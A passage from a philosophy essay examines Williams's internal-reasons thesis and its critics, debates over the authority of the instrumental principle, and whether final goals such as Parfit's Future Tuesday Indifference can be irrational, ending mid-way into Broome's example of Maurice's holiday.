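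Cohon also objects to Williams's claim that no process of rational deliberation could give Owen a motive that didn't come from his existing ones. Williams has declined to say what counts as rational deliberation, and he has allowed that imagination can create new desires, so it's hard to see how he can rule out an exercise of imagination that creates the new motive from nothing. Cohon doesn't think this proves that there are external reasons, since making a pointless sandwich is not a good example of rationality. Anyone who believes in external reasons still has to describe a consideration that would move every well-informed and rational person, and to say what error someone makes if it doesn't move them.

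Christine Korsgaard makes a more general objection in "Skepticism about Practical Reason" (1986). Finlay (2009) explains in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons* that Korsgaard distinguishes doubt about whether reason by itself can move people from doubt about whether it gives any guidance on what motives they should have. Williams appears to argue from the first doubt to a conclusion about what reasons there are. Korsgaard argues that he can't do this, because the first doubt depends on the second. We can't know that Owen's reasoning would never lead him to join the army until we know which principles belong to reasoning. If some principle of pure practical reason required everyone to do a certain thing, then people who reasoned correctly would conclude that they should do it, whatever motives they started with, and anyone whom it failed to move would be less than fully rational.

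Williams largely agreed, saying in a later essay that he had "no basic disagreement" with her paper. If everyone has a capacity for practical reason, and using it properly would lead everyone to respond to some consideration, then that consideration is an internal reason for everyone. Finlay notes that Williams even attributed to Kant the view that there are only internal reasons. But Williams didn't accept that philosophers could take the capacity for granted, and wrote that someone who claims that every rational deliberator is committed to morality "cannot get that conclusion for nothing".

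This is a large concession, and I think readers who cite Williams in support of instrumentalism have overlooked it.

Korsgaard has shown that Williams's argument gives instrumentalism no independent support. We can't tell from the story of Owen Wingrave whether reason itself makes demands on everyone's motives.

### Could Owen see the light?

John McDowell, in "Might There Be External Reasons?" (1995), accepts that Owen's new motive must come from considering the matter aright, to use Williams's phrase, but denies that this requires Owen to reason correctly from the motives he already has. Finlay reports that McDowell thinks a person might come to see things properly through something more like conversion.

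Suppose a man grows up finding other people's pain funny. He falls seriously ill, and a neighbour he has always mocked nurses him for a month. Afterwards he no longer finds people's pain funny. He didn't reason his way to this change from his old motives, yet he may now see cruelty more accurately. If so, it is natural to say that he always had a reason to stop but couldn't see it.

Replying to McDowell, Williams conceded that he had been wrong to make "irrational" the crucial term, since people who believe in external reasons needn't accuse anyone of irrationality. But he insisted that a claim about a person's reasons should be specifically about that person. If "he has a reason to stop" means only that a good man would stop, then we are applying a general standard to him and learn nothing about him in particular.

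This reply shows that reasons must fit the person, but not that they must fit his motives. A man with an uncontrollable temper may have a reason to walk out of an argument that a calmer man would have a reason to stay for. But his temper is a fact about him, and someone who believes in external reasons can take account of it as easily as Williams can.

Williams says that a continuum runs from rational thought to conversion, which makes his dispute with McDowell harder to state precisely. If being nursed for a month can count as a very ambitious exercise of the imagination, then the cruel man had an internal reason to stop, and McDowell and Williams agree about him. Otherwise, Williams has to say that the man is wrong to claim he had a reason all along.

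### Who decides what counts as sound?

The answer depends on what makes a deliberative route sound. In *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, Lillehammer (2000) argues that Williams and his allies cannot explain this consistently, whether or not the standards of sound deliberation depend on what the agent wants.

Suppose the standards of sound deliberation depend on what the agent wants. On one version of this view, deliberation is sound if it follows whatever principles the agent wants to follow. But a man might want to act only on false beliefs, and he couldn't do it, because he would need some true beliefs about which of his beliefs were false. On another version, deliberation is sound if it gets the agent what he wants. Then a botched calculation would be sound whenever it happened to turn out well, and Lillehammer thinks that we would be back with the sub-Humean model.

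Suppose instead that the standards hold whatever the agent wants. Deliberating is something people do, so if an agent ought to deliberate in certain ways regardless of his desires, Lillehammer says, then he has reasons to act that don't depend on his desires. These are external reasons. Lillehammer's point is that anyone who relies on the idea of a sound route is already committed to external reasons, though he doesn't himself claim that they exist.

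Williams tried to keep the standards of sound deliberation tied to the agent's motives. He held that sound deliberation corrects a person's facts and logic but doesn't supply him with moral concerns, because every rational deliberator has "a general interest in being factually and rationally correctly informed". Sobel objects that Williams gives no argument that everyone has this interest, although he had told the defenders of morality that they couldn't assume their conclusion without argument. And even if everyone did have it, it would show only that they have a reason to become informed. If all rational people wanted to look at great works of art, it wouldn't follow that sound deliberation has to be done in front of them.

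Sobel recommends letting a person's motives determine her reasons but not the standards of sound deliberation. This looks like the option that Lillehammer says brings in external reasons. But Lillehammer's argument depends on assuming that a standard for doing something well is also a reason to do it, which we can doubt. A sonnet has fourteen lines whether or not anyone has a reason to write one. Similarly, a conclusion may follow soundly from a person's aims even if she has no reason to work it out.

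Lillehammer considers a related reply, that the standards of sound deliberation come from theoretical reason, which concerns what to believe. He answers that someone with no practical reason to be theoretically rational plausibly has no theoretical reason to think in one way rather than another. This seems wrong, because black clouds are evidence that it will rain even for someone who has no reason to think about the weather.

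So Lillehammer's dilemma doesn't refute Williams, but it does show that he needs to explain why facts, logic and imagination belong to sound deliberation and concern for other people does not. Sobel believes that someone who ties reasons to motives can explain this, but he doesn't try to in his article.

### Reasons that knowledge would destroy

Lillehammer also describes a man who can't imagine how his actions affect others. If he could, he would want to behave differently. But he can't get there by deliberating, because he is bad at it, and only something like therapy would help. If a reason requires a deliberative route that he could take himself, he has no reason to change.

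One way to deal with such people is to ask what a better-informed version of them would advise. Michael Smith has defended an account of this kind for reasons, and Peter Railton for a person's good. Sobel calls the actual person A and her ideally informed counterpart A+. We should ask what A+ would recommend to A, not simply what A+ would want for herself. A+ knows everything relevant, so she doesn't need more information, but A may need it badly. A+ may also have developed a taste for expensive wines that A can't tell from cheap ones.

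Sobel thinks anyone who takes this step has to give up the requirement that a reason could explain someone's acting for it. Suppose people are glad to have tried a singular taste once but never want it again. A+ knows what it is like and would tell A to try it. So A has a reason to try it, but the taste itself could never motivate anybody. Before trying it, A doesn't know what it is like, and afterwards she doesn't want it again. Sobel calls reasons fragile when becoming ideally informed would destroy them, and he thinks they are common. They are external reasons by Williams's definition.

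He also argues that the requirement couldn't have supported Williams's thesis in the first place. If it demands only that the agent could *somehow* come to act on the consideration, it rules out almost nothing. A woman might come to count blades of grass, for example, if radical brain surgery gave her a passion for it. To exclude such cases, we have to add that the agent must come to act on the consideration by sound deliberation from the motives she already has. But the requirement is then the same as Williams's thesis, so it can't be an argument for it.

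This second criticism seems right as far as it goes. The case of the singular taste is less clear. A could try it because a friend tells her she'll be glad she did, and then the fact that she'll be glad explains her action. Whether the case refutes Williams depends on whether we identify her reason with this fact or with the taste. Williams had also said that an unknown fact must bear closely on what the agent is doing before it gives her a reason, and Finlay thinks Williams would refuse to count reasons of this sort as internal. Williams later moved some way towards the advisors. In a passage from 2001 that Queloz quotes, he compares his theory's stance to that of an imaginative, informed advisor who takes seriously the words "If I were you".

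Sobel thinks that our reasons do depend on our motivational sets, but that Williams connected the two in the wrong way. His criticism therefore doesn't support Owen's family, since a well-informed advisor who started from Owen's own concerns would presumably tell him to stay out of the army.

### What do we mean by a reason?

Finlay thinks the critics have misread Williams's argument, so most of these objections do not apply to it. The critics take Williams to begin from the claim that a reason must be able to motivate. They disagree about whether it must motivate an ideally rational person or just someone who deliberates soundly, and about whether the motivational set contains only desire-like states or any disposition to respond. These two disagreements produce four versions of the argument, and Finlay finds all of them weak. Some assume a controversial theory of rationality or motivation,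 and the others come close to stating the conclusion as a premise. Williams knew about many of these problems and defended his argument for more than twenty years.

On Finlay's reading, Williams begins instead from what the word "reason" means. If you believe that something is a reason for you to act, you believe that it explains why you *would* act if you deliberated soundly. Donald Davidson had argued in 1963 that the reasons that justify an action are a kind of explanation of it, and his view was influential when Williams was writing. Williams amended it to handle cases like the petrol example, where a person acts on a false belief.

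Suppose Owen asks himself whether family tradition is a reason for him to enlist. He is asking whether it explains why he would enlist if he deliberated soundly. He considers what he is like and finds nothing that would make him respond to family tradition in that way, so he has no grounds for thinking it is a reason. It doesn't help to point out that he would respond if he believed it was a reason, because he could say the same about an irrelevant fact, such as the number of buttons on the uniform.

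On this reading, the argument doesn't rely on an instrumentalist view of rationality, and it can allow that beliefs move people. But it depends heavily on the claim about meaning, which Finlay regards as its weakest point. He prefers to say that a reason explains why *to* act, or why acting would be good in some respect. If that is what Owen's family mean, their claim is about the army and the Wingraves, and Owen's psychology can't show that it is false.

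Finlay's reading also has some trouble with what Williams wrote later. On this reading, a person working out his reasons treats his own motives as evidence about what he would do. Queloz quotes Williams as saying that, when someone is making a decision, his motivational state "does not primarily act as evidence" for his conviction about what it makes sense to do, and that the conviction instead *expresses* that state.

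Queloz illustrates the difference with the belief that every human being deserves equal consideration. Someone who holds this belief and stops to help a stranger thinks about the stranger, not about satisfying his own desire for equality. According to Williams, he wouldn't have a reason to help if he lacked the relevant motives, but the motives don't have to appear in his reasoning, just as we need eyes to see but don't see our own eyes.

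The same is true when someone reconsiders a final goal. The clerk in Crewe thinks about his wife and the next four hundred platforms, and his loyalty to her shows in how he now sees those platforms. He doesn't list his desires and check whether stations are still among them.

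## Is taking the means to your ends itself a demand of reason?

The man who doesn't reach for the persimmon on top of his refrigerator seems to have broken the instrumental principle, which requires people to take the necessary means to their ends or give up those ends.

Few philosophers feel a need to defend this principle. Finlay's *Against All Reason* quotes R. Jay Wallace's remark that people have widely seen it as "the single unproblematic requirement of practical reason". But the principle is awkward for anyone who also holds the Humean theory of reasons, because we can ask why the man should take the means to his ends.

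One answer is that he wants to be someone who does. Then the principle doesn't apply to anyone who lacks that want. Some philosophers suggest that everybody has it, perhaps because of evolution, but Finlay points out that people could have lacked it. The man would seem just as irrational without it. The other answer is that reason requires him to take the means whatever he wants, in which case at least one requirement doesn't come from desire. Rationalists, who think that reason makes demands of its own, will then ask why there can't be others, such as a demand not to cheat one's business partner.

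An instrumentalist who rejects the Humean theory of reasons avoids this problem, because she doesn't claim that every requirement comes from desire. She still has to explain what is wrong with the man in the kitchen.

### Can the principle stand alone?

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, takes the objection furthest. She asks what makes the principle something people ought to follow, rather than a description of how they behave. She assumes that a principle can't guide anybody who couldn't violate it, and she thinks that nobody could violate this one on Hume's view. On her reading, Hume identifies a person's end with what he wants most, and takes what he wants most to be whatever he actually does. If so, the man who stood still didn't neglect his end, because standing still was what he wanted most.

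Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares a principle that no one can violate to the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who claims to rule the sun but checks an almanac before ordering it to set. Nobody disobeys him, because he orders only what would have happened anyway. Some economists have the same problem, because they define preferring one thing to another as being disposed to choose it, which means no one can fail to do what she prefers.

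Korsgaard sees two ways for a Humean to separate people's ends from what they do, and she thinks both go beyond instrumentalism. The Humean could say that people's ends are what they have *reason* to want, but this introduces a standard for ends. Or the Humean could distinguish what people really want from what they are tempted to do at the moment, but would then have to add that they ought to pursue what they really want, which isn't a rule about means.

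Korsgaard ultimately concludes that reason can't require people to take the means to their ends unless it also requires them to have certain ends. Suppose a woman decides to learn the trumpet this winter and must buy one to do so. Her decision is a fact about her, just as being left-handed is. If she has no reason to learn the trumpet, it's hard to see how merely deciding to learn it could oblige her to spend the money. Korsgaard thinks the obligation comes from the person's autonomy, her capacity to give laws to herself, and that morality gets its authority from the same capacity.

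At most, the trumpet example shows that the woman needs some reason to learn the trumpet, and she can have a reason without being required to learn it. A Humean will say her reason is that she loves the sound. Some of Kant's defenders also think Korsgaard goes too far. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, which defends Kant's theory of hypothetical imperatives, maintains that instrumental norms can exist without moral ones.

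People also pursue ends they think they have no good reason to pursue. A man who has given up smoking may decide to have a cigarette, though he believes he shouldn't, and drive across town to the only shop still open. If he left his wallet at home on purpose, he would be making a second mistake. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, calls the skill people show in such cases cleverness. He agrees with Korsgaard that we have a capacity for choice that beliefs and desires don't explain, but he doubts that choosing an end always means endorsing it. If the smoker must take his wallet even though he doesn't endorse his end, the requirement to take the means to an end can't depend on endorsing it.

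### Take the means or drop the end

Whether the ends need any support depends partly on what the principle requires, and philosophers read it in two ways. On the narrow-scope reading, if you have an end and believe that some means is necessary to it, you are required to take that means. On the wide-scope reading, you are required *either* to take the means *or* to give up the end. (You could also comply by ceasing to believe that the means is necessary.)

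An example from Finlay shows how the two requirements differ. A man plans to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, then realises that he could get one only by stealing it. Appalled, he drops the plan. He has satisfied the wide-scope requirement, because giving up the end is one way to satisfy it. But he has violated the narrow-scope requirement, under which he had to steal the ring while he still had the plan and knew what it would take. That requirement stopped applying once he dropped the plan, but he dropped the plan instead of doing what was required.

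Most of us think he did the sensible thing, which favours the wide-scope reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a ruler who intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If the narrow-scope reading is right, and people ought to do whatever rationality requires, then he ought to intend the murder. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, because the ruler's own ambition would be enough to justify the means to it.

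Dreier uses an example from chess to explain how the wide-scope reading blocks the inference. A player in check must move the king, put a piece in the way or capture the attacker, but it doesn't follow that he must move the king. Similarly, the ruler must give up his ambition, revise his belief or intend the murder, but it doesn't follow that he must intend the murder.

This reading also weakens Korsgaard's argument. A person who believes two contradictory things has gone wrong even if there is no reason to hold either belief. Similarly, the woman who intends to learn the trumpet and refuses to get one may have gone wrong even if learning it would waste her winter. Finlay lists Korsgaard among the philosophers who read the principle this way, so she can't object to the reading itself.

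She can still ask why anyone should care whether their intentions fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to answer. Jonathan Way points out that someone who keeps an end without intending the means wastes attention monitoring her progress towards something she won't get. Michael Bratman argues that we have a reason to govern ourselves, and that someone who is incoherent in this way isn't governing herself. These are plausible things to value, but a consistent Humean about reasons can appeal to them only if the person in question values them. Someone who doesn't mind wasting her attention and has no interest in governing herself would have no reason to be coherent.

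### A desire that wouldn't help

James Dreier, in "Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality" (1997), argues that the principle can't depend on a desire, and that this gives it a special status. He borrows from a dialogue Lewis Carroll published in 1895. In it, a Tortoise grants Achilles that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. But he won't accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise, that if the first two are true then the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise grants it and still won't draw the conclusion. The same thing happens when Achilles adds another premise linking all of these to the conclusion, and he could go on adding premises for ever.

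The practical version runs as follows:

1. A woman wants to stay dry and believes that she will stay dry only if she takes her umbrella. The belief doesn't move her in the slightest to take it.
2. If the instrumental principle depended on a desire, we could cure her by giving her the missing one, a desire to take the means to her ends.
3. Suppose she now has it. She can see that taking the umbrella would satisfy this new desire, but that makes taking the umbrella a means to something she wants, and means don't move her.
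4. A third desire, to act on the second, would leave her in the same position, and so would any number of others.

So whatever she lacks, it isn't a desire. According to Dreier, the instrumental principle must therefore apply to people whatever they happen to want.

This also gives him an answer to the rationalists who ask why there can't be other such requirements. Suppose a man doesn't care about honesty. If we gave him a desire to be honest, and he took the means to his ends in the normal way, he would start handing in the wallets he found. A desire could make up for his indifference to honesty, but no desire could give anyone a reason to act without the instrumental principle. A sceptic about morality can therefore accept that principle and go on doubting the other proposed requirements, though he can no longer say that *all* requirements come from desires.

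The regress shows that the woman needs something other than another desire in order to act. It is less clear that she *ought* to have it. A man who can no longer form new memories can't cure himself by memorising a rule that he must remember things, but we don't conclude that reason requires him to remember. *Dummett, Achilles and the Tortoise* (Engel, 2004) describes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that the Tortoise in the original puzzle lacks know-how rather than knowledge. If the woman with the umbrella has the same trouble, she is missing an ability.

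### Why must there be a reason for the end?

Hubin thinks it is a mistake to demand a further ground. His earlier paper, *What's Special About Humeanism* (1999), split the Humean view into two claims. The first is that anyone with a reason for an end has a reason for the means to it. The second is the Humean theory of reasons.

Hubin thinks the first claim is harmless when properly understood. If a hiker dying of thirst has a reason to drink a cold beer, and the Devil offers him one in exchange for his child's soul, it follows that he has a reason to hand over the soul. Hubin says the hiker may well have such a reason, but the reasons against are so much weightier that mentioning it would be misleading. He adds that the hiker could describe his end more carefully, since he presumably doesn't want a beer regardless of what he must give up for it.

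The trouble comes from the second claim. Hubin sets it out as three statements that a Humean may be tempted to accept together:

- Practical reason endorses a thing only because it serves an agent's ends.
- Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Nobody can rationally assess a final goal in itself.

If all three are true, practical reason endorses nothing at all. Hubin gives up the second.

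He defends this with a comparison from the philosophy of law. A parking regulation is valid because a council made it using powers given by a statute, and this chain must end in a basic rule. Hans Kelsen thought the basic rule could make other rules valid only if it was valid itself. He could find nothing that made it valid, so he said that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart answered that the basic rule is neither valid nor invalid. People simply accept it, and calling any other rule valid means that it meets the basic rule's test. Hart compared Kelsen's worry to worrying that we can't prove the standard metre bar in Paris is correct.

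Hubin says the same about final goals. They are brute facts about a person's psychology, neither advisable nor inadvisable in themselves. Calling an action rationally advisable for her just means that it stands in the right relation to those goals. Korsgaard had objected that a Humean must add a principle that people ought to pursue what they really want. Hubin replies that this is what the Humean already claims.

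Unlike the king in *The Little Prince*, who commands only what would happen anyway, he sets a standard that people can fail to meet. He gives the example of Amelia, who most wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She bites her tongue at every visit because she thinks harmony will bring this about, when only standing up for herself would work. Judged by her own ends, both her silence and her attempt to keep the peace are inadvisable.

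Warren Quinn had raised a harder problem. He imagined having a strange disposition to turn on any radio he saw that was off, and he couldn't see that this gave him any reason to turn radios on. Hubin agrees, but says that being disposed to do something isn't the same as valuing it. We might add to the case that Quinn is pleased when radios are on and regrets the ones he missed. Hubin suspects that Quinn would still have seen no reason to turn them on, and many readers won't either.

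Hubin answers that we should expect less of instrumental rationality. When he calls an action rationally advisable he isn't recommending it, and he says he would urge committed Nazis to act *against* the reasons they have in this sense. This makes his position consistent, but it leaves unexplained much of what Korsgaard wanted to explain. Amelia can agree that standing up to her mother would best serve her ends and still ask why she should do what best serves them. Hubin can reply that this standard is based on her own values, which gives her a special relation to it. That explains well why she will probably care about the standard, but it doesn't show that she would be making a mistake if she didn't.

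### Is there any such rule?

Finlay goes further and says that there is no such demand of reason. He says any such demand would have to be possible to violate, and anyone who is reasoning would have to be able to see that it is reasonable to expect this of her.

A simple version, that a person ought to do whatever is a means to what she desires, fails the second test. Some means are beyond her powers, she may not know of others, and there may be several ways to achieve the same end. So he restricts the command to means that she can take and believes to be necessary. After considering the case of the sapphire ring, he also lets her give up the end instead of taking the means.

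The principle is still too broad if it applies to everything a person desires. Suppose someone values world peace for its own sake and comes to believe that only killing half the world's population would achieve it. She can't reasonably be expected to start killing, and it seems just as unreasonable to expect her to stop valuing peace. She'll go on valuing it and despair. The principle must therefore concern ends that a person has committed herself to, or, in Kant's terms, ends that she wills.

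If willing an end means pursuing it, though, the principle fails the first test, because someone who doesn't try to do what she knows is necessary isn't pursuing the end. Defining it as intending the end looks more promising, since a woman can decide tonight to drive to work tomorrow without doing anything about it yet. But if she lies in bed in the morning, knowing that she has to get up now, we may doubt that she still intends to go. *Against All Reason* concludes that some versions of the principle pass one test and some pass the other, but none passes both.

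On this view, the man in the kitchen likes the idea of a persimmon but hasn't made getting one his end. Finlay still holds that what people ought to do depends on what they desire. A woman who wants to stay dry ought to take her umbrella, and this "ought" comes from her desire, not from a general command of reason. He presents this as a defence of Hume, who on the sceptical reading never accepted the instrumental principle either.

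Ordinary procrastination is the difficult case for Finlay. A man means to file his tax return by midnight. At ten he knows that he must start at once, but he watches another episode, still telling himself that he's going to file. Finlay has to say that the man no longer intends to file or has lost track of the time. Sometimes that will be true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives some reasons to think that real violations are rarer than they look. For example, a student who intends to get a doctorate need not intend *now* to submit the final paperwork, since she can trust herself to intend it when the day comes. But Finlay needs violations to be impossible, and it is hard to believe that nobody has ever put off a task in this way while still intending to do it.

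Finlay also admits a gap in the argument. It covers only people who take no adequate means to their ends, but someone who picks an obviously worse means for no good reason is arguably irrational too. He thinks he could extend the argument to such people, but he doesn't do so there.

If procrastinators violate the principle, the wide-scope reading best describes their mistake, which they can make however good or bad their ends are. In that case, Korsgaard has shown that a Humean can't derive the principle's authority from desires alone, and Dreier accepts this. She hasn't shown that reason requires people to have any particular final goal.

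### Finding means without a command

Much of this dispute concerns the authority of the instrumental principle, which is easy to confuse with the ability to work out means to an end. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* separates the question of how someone can achieve what she wants, which is a theoretical question about what is the case, from the question of what she ought to do about it. A satellite navigator answers the first kind of question very well. It finds the shortest route from Leeds to Dover without being under any obligation to do so, and explaining where the instrumental principle gets its authority wouldn't help it find a shorter one.

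The same distinction holds for people. Someone can sincerely accept that she ought to take the means to her ends but be very bad at working out what those means are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that failing to intend the means is only a sign that an agent is working badly, and implies nothing about what she has reason to do. Similarly, a heart that pumps too little blood falls short of a standard for hearts without violating any demand.

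Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeded, it wouldn't make anyone worse at getting what they want. A burglar whose ends have no authority would not be rationally required to bring a crowbar, but he would probably still bring one.

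## Can a final goal be irrational because of what it aims at?

A critic of rational immunity only has to describe one final goal that is irrational because of what it aims at, in someone who has no false beliefs and no competing wants. She doesn't need to settle where the instrumental principle gets its authority. Wicked goals make poor examples, because a Humean will call them wicked but not irrational. So critics have often chosen goals that hurt nobody else and seem pointless.

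### The man who didn't mind Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Given a choice between a mildly painful operation on Wednesday and an agonising one on Tuesday, he picks Tuesday. He has no superstitions about Tuesdays, and he knows that the pain will be his and will hurt as much as on any other day.

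The man who would let the world perish to avoid a scratch on his finger at least treats all his own scratches alike. Parfit's man agrees that his own agony matters but makes an exception for one day of the week, and he cannot say what is special about that day. Parfit thinks a preference based on such an arbitrary distinction is irrational, whatever else the man wants.

A Humean can reply that many preferences have no further basis. A woman who prefers her blue mug to her green one may not be able to say what is better about blue, and nobody calls her irrational. But her preference doesn't lead her to choose agony, so this reply alone will persuade few people.

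Sharon Street gave a better one in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", by working out what such a man would be like. Richard Chappell sets out and criticises her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

Suppose first that the man is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, so his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he books the agonising operation, and on Tuesday he begs the surgeon to stop. If he sees this coming, he'll have to arrange on Monday to stop himself from backing out, perhaps by paying the porters to ignore his objections. Street says that the earlier and later stages of such a man are in effect at war. Something has certainly gone wrong, but the fault may be that the man on Monday is cruel to the man on Tuesday, or that he can't stick to a plan. Neither would show that what he wants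 on Monday is irrational in itself.

His attitudes fit together only if he also doesn't mind Tuesday's pain on Tuesday. He doesn't dread it beforehand or regret it afterwards, and during the operation he feels the knife but doesn't want the feeling to stop. A Buddhist monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him might be in a similar state. Someone in this state feels pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it seems quite sensible for the man to have his operations on Tuesday, the one day when he won't suffer.

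Street also explains how someone like this could exist. She calls him Indy and supposes that some bizarre evolutionary history gave him a regular mental cycle, and that he feels detached from pain during one part of it, which happens to fall on Tuesdays. Once we describe him as coherent in this way, the charge of irrationality is much less convincing. It seemed convincing because we were imagining someone like ourselves who was ignoring what he was about to go through.

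Chappell objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit described. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon with no way of telling the date, he would notice one day that his pains had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His indifference doesn't depend on any belief about the date, so he may not care about Tuesdays as such and may just have the ordinary preference for having pains when they won't make him suffer.

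Chappell imagines a man, Indy, whose psychology is the same every day and who is supposedly indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays because they are Tuesdays. To test this, Chappell gives him a choice involving a machine that can produce any experience. Indy can suffer intensely on Tuesday, while the machine makes him believe it's Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain, or he can suffer moderately on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he isn't really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he will suffer horribly because of which day it is, and Chappell finds this as irrational as ever.

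This test isolates the preference Parfit had in mind, but Chappell relies on our reaction to it and doesn't say what mistake the man makes. When he chooses Tuesday, his beliefs are true and his attitudes are consistent. A Humean can explain our reaction by pointing out that anyone we have met who claimed not to mind being tortured next Tuesday was joking or hadn't thought about it. We find it hard to set this experience aside, even when we are asked to. Williams said something similar about the man with no interest in the medicine he needed.

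Many people will still think the man is making a mistake, and the Humean has to say they are wrong. These people could instead say that he has an overwhelming reason to choose Wednesday but isn't irrational, and someone might say something similar about the madman with the nuclear button. That view is compatible with rational immunity but counts against the Humean theory of reasons.

### Mud and radios

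Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) has a simpler example. A man says that he wants a saucer of mud, but that he doesn't want it for anything. Anscombe thinks we would then try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps he enjoys the smell of the river, or wants something all his own. If he says that nothing about the mud appeals to him and that he just happens to want it, she thinks he is talking nonsense.

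Anscombe's complaint is that we can't understand the man, not that he has reasoned badly. Her complaint limits what can count as wanting something, but the limit is generous, because almost anything can appeal to somebody in some way. Fehige even lists her among writers who are by and large instrumentalists.

He also discusses the desire for mud, along with desires to count blades of grass and to drink paint. He points out that anyone with such a desire probably has others she should take into account, such as to stay alive or not to be stared at. But if none of those is at stake, and she has pictured the mud fully and strongly wants it, he thinks she should go ahead. He says it is as rational for some people to act on desires that amaze him as it is for him to act on desires that amaze them.

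This answer wouldn't work for Warren Quinn's man, who turns on radios but sees nothing good about their being on. Fehige agrees with Quinn that the man has no reason to turn them on, but traces the problem to the idea that a desire is just a tendency to act. Suppose we ask someone who has bought an early Rembrandt whether the purchase was wise. It would be bizarre to answer "Yes, for I had a tendency to", or to say that a gland in the brain had caused it. But the buyer could sensibly say that he had set his heart on the painting. On Fehige's account, only the last answer mentions a desire, so the radio man has no desire to turn on radios.

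The harder case for Fehige, as for Hubin's reply to Quinn, is a man who is also delighted at the thought of a radio playing. Fehige says that a person can be pleased now at the thought of flowers growing on his grave, and so want them there, without expecting to enjoy them. Similarly, the man might want a radio to be playing in a locked house where nobody can hear it, without wanting this for the sake of the pleasure. Fehige has to say that the man then has a reason to turn it on. Readers who see no such reason will conclude that the theory produces too many reasons.

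Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, argues that the force of this complaint depends on the assumption that a reason is roughly as strong as the desire behind it. A Humean who rejects the assumption can say that the man has a reason to turn on the radio, but a very slight one. She then has to explain what gives reasons their weight.

The radio man is an awkward counterexample to rational immunity. Quinn argues that the man has no *reason* to turn on radios, but it doesn't follow that he is irrational if he does. People hum, doodle and step over cracks in the pavement for no reason, and we don't usually think they are making a mistake.

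### If reason demands only coherence

John Broome, in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), distinguishes two kinds of Humean, who agree that no single preference is irrational. The extreme Humean stops there, while the moderate adds that some *sets* of preferences are irrational to hold together. Some of these sets fail to match means to ends. For example, a man might prefer the result of taking the train to the result of driving, have no feelings about trains or cars in themselves, and still prefer to drive. Other sets break rules of consistency such as transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C not prefer C to A.

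The usual argument for transitivity is a money pump. Suppose a woman owns a print, A, and has £10. She prefers print B to A, C to B, and A to C, and she will pay £1 to exchange any print for one she prefers. A dealer who owns B and C can then do the following:

1. He offers her B for A and £1. She accepts, and has B and £9.
2. He offers her C for B and £1. She accepts, and has C and £8.
3. He offers her A for C and £1. She accepts, and has A and £7.

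She has the print she started with and is £3 poorer, and the dealer can begin again. We can criticise her without a theory of which prints are good, because she herself would rather have A and £10 than A and £7.

She might see what the dealer is planning and refuse the first exchange. Defenders of the argument have devised longer sequences of offers to catch people who think ahead, and philosophers still disagree about how many of these sequences work. But the simple version is enough to show the kind of fault a moderate Humean has in mind. Each of the woman's three preferences is harmless on its own, and the fault lies in having all three at once.

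A dealer could also money-pump Parfit's man if his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he'd pay £1 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, although it would hurt more, and early on Tuesday he'd pay £1 to move it back. He would be back where he started, but £2 poorer. The dealer couldn't do this to a man who is always indifferent to pain on Tuesdays, even when it is Tuesday, so a moderate Humean can criticise the first man but not the second.

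Transitivity is also one of the rules, or axioms, that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They considered preferences between lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Textbooks now usually give four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
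- Transitivity: an agent who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability of getting A, with C otherwise, that she finds exactly as good as having B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, as long as whatever she gets otherwise is the same in both cases.

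Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. To find a lottery's expected utility, we multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

The axioms restrict the pattern of a person's preferences but not what he values, so they allow very strange utilities. Suppose a man gives a saucer of mud a utility of 1, a long and happy retirement 0.4, and a miserable one 0. If he can have the happy retirement for certain, or toss a coin for the mud or the miserable retirement, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This is more than 0.4, so he tosses the coin. His preferences can satisfy all four axioms. If we swapped the numbers for the mud and the happy retirement, he would choose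 the happy retirement, as most of us would, and he would be exactly as consistent as before.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, says that theories of this kind are formal versions of the moderate Humean view, if we read them as accounts of how people should choose. The view is attractive because it gives reason a role without using it to judge people's tastes, but Broome thinks it is unstable.

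### Maurice's holiday

Broome's example is a man called Maurice, who is choosing how to spend a holiday. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and sit at home. (He thinks there is nothing cowardly about turning them down for Rome, which is a cultured thing to do.)

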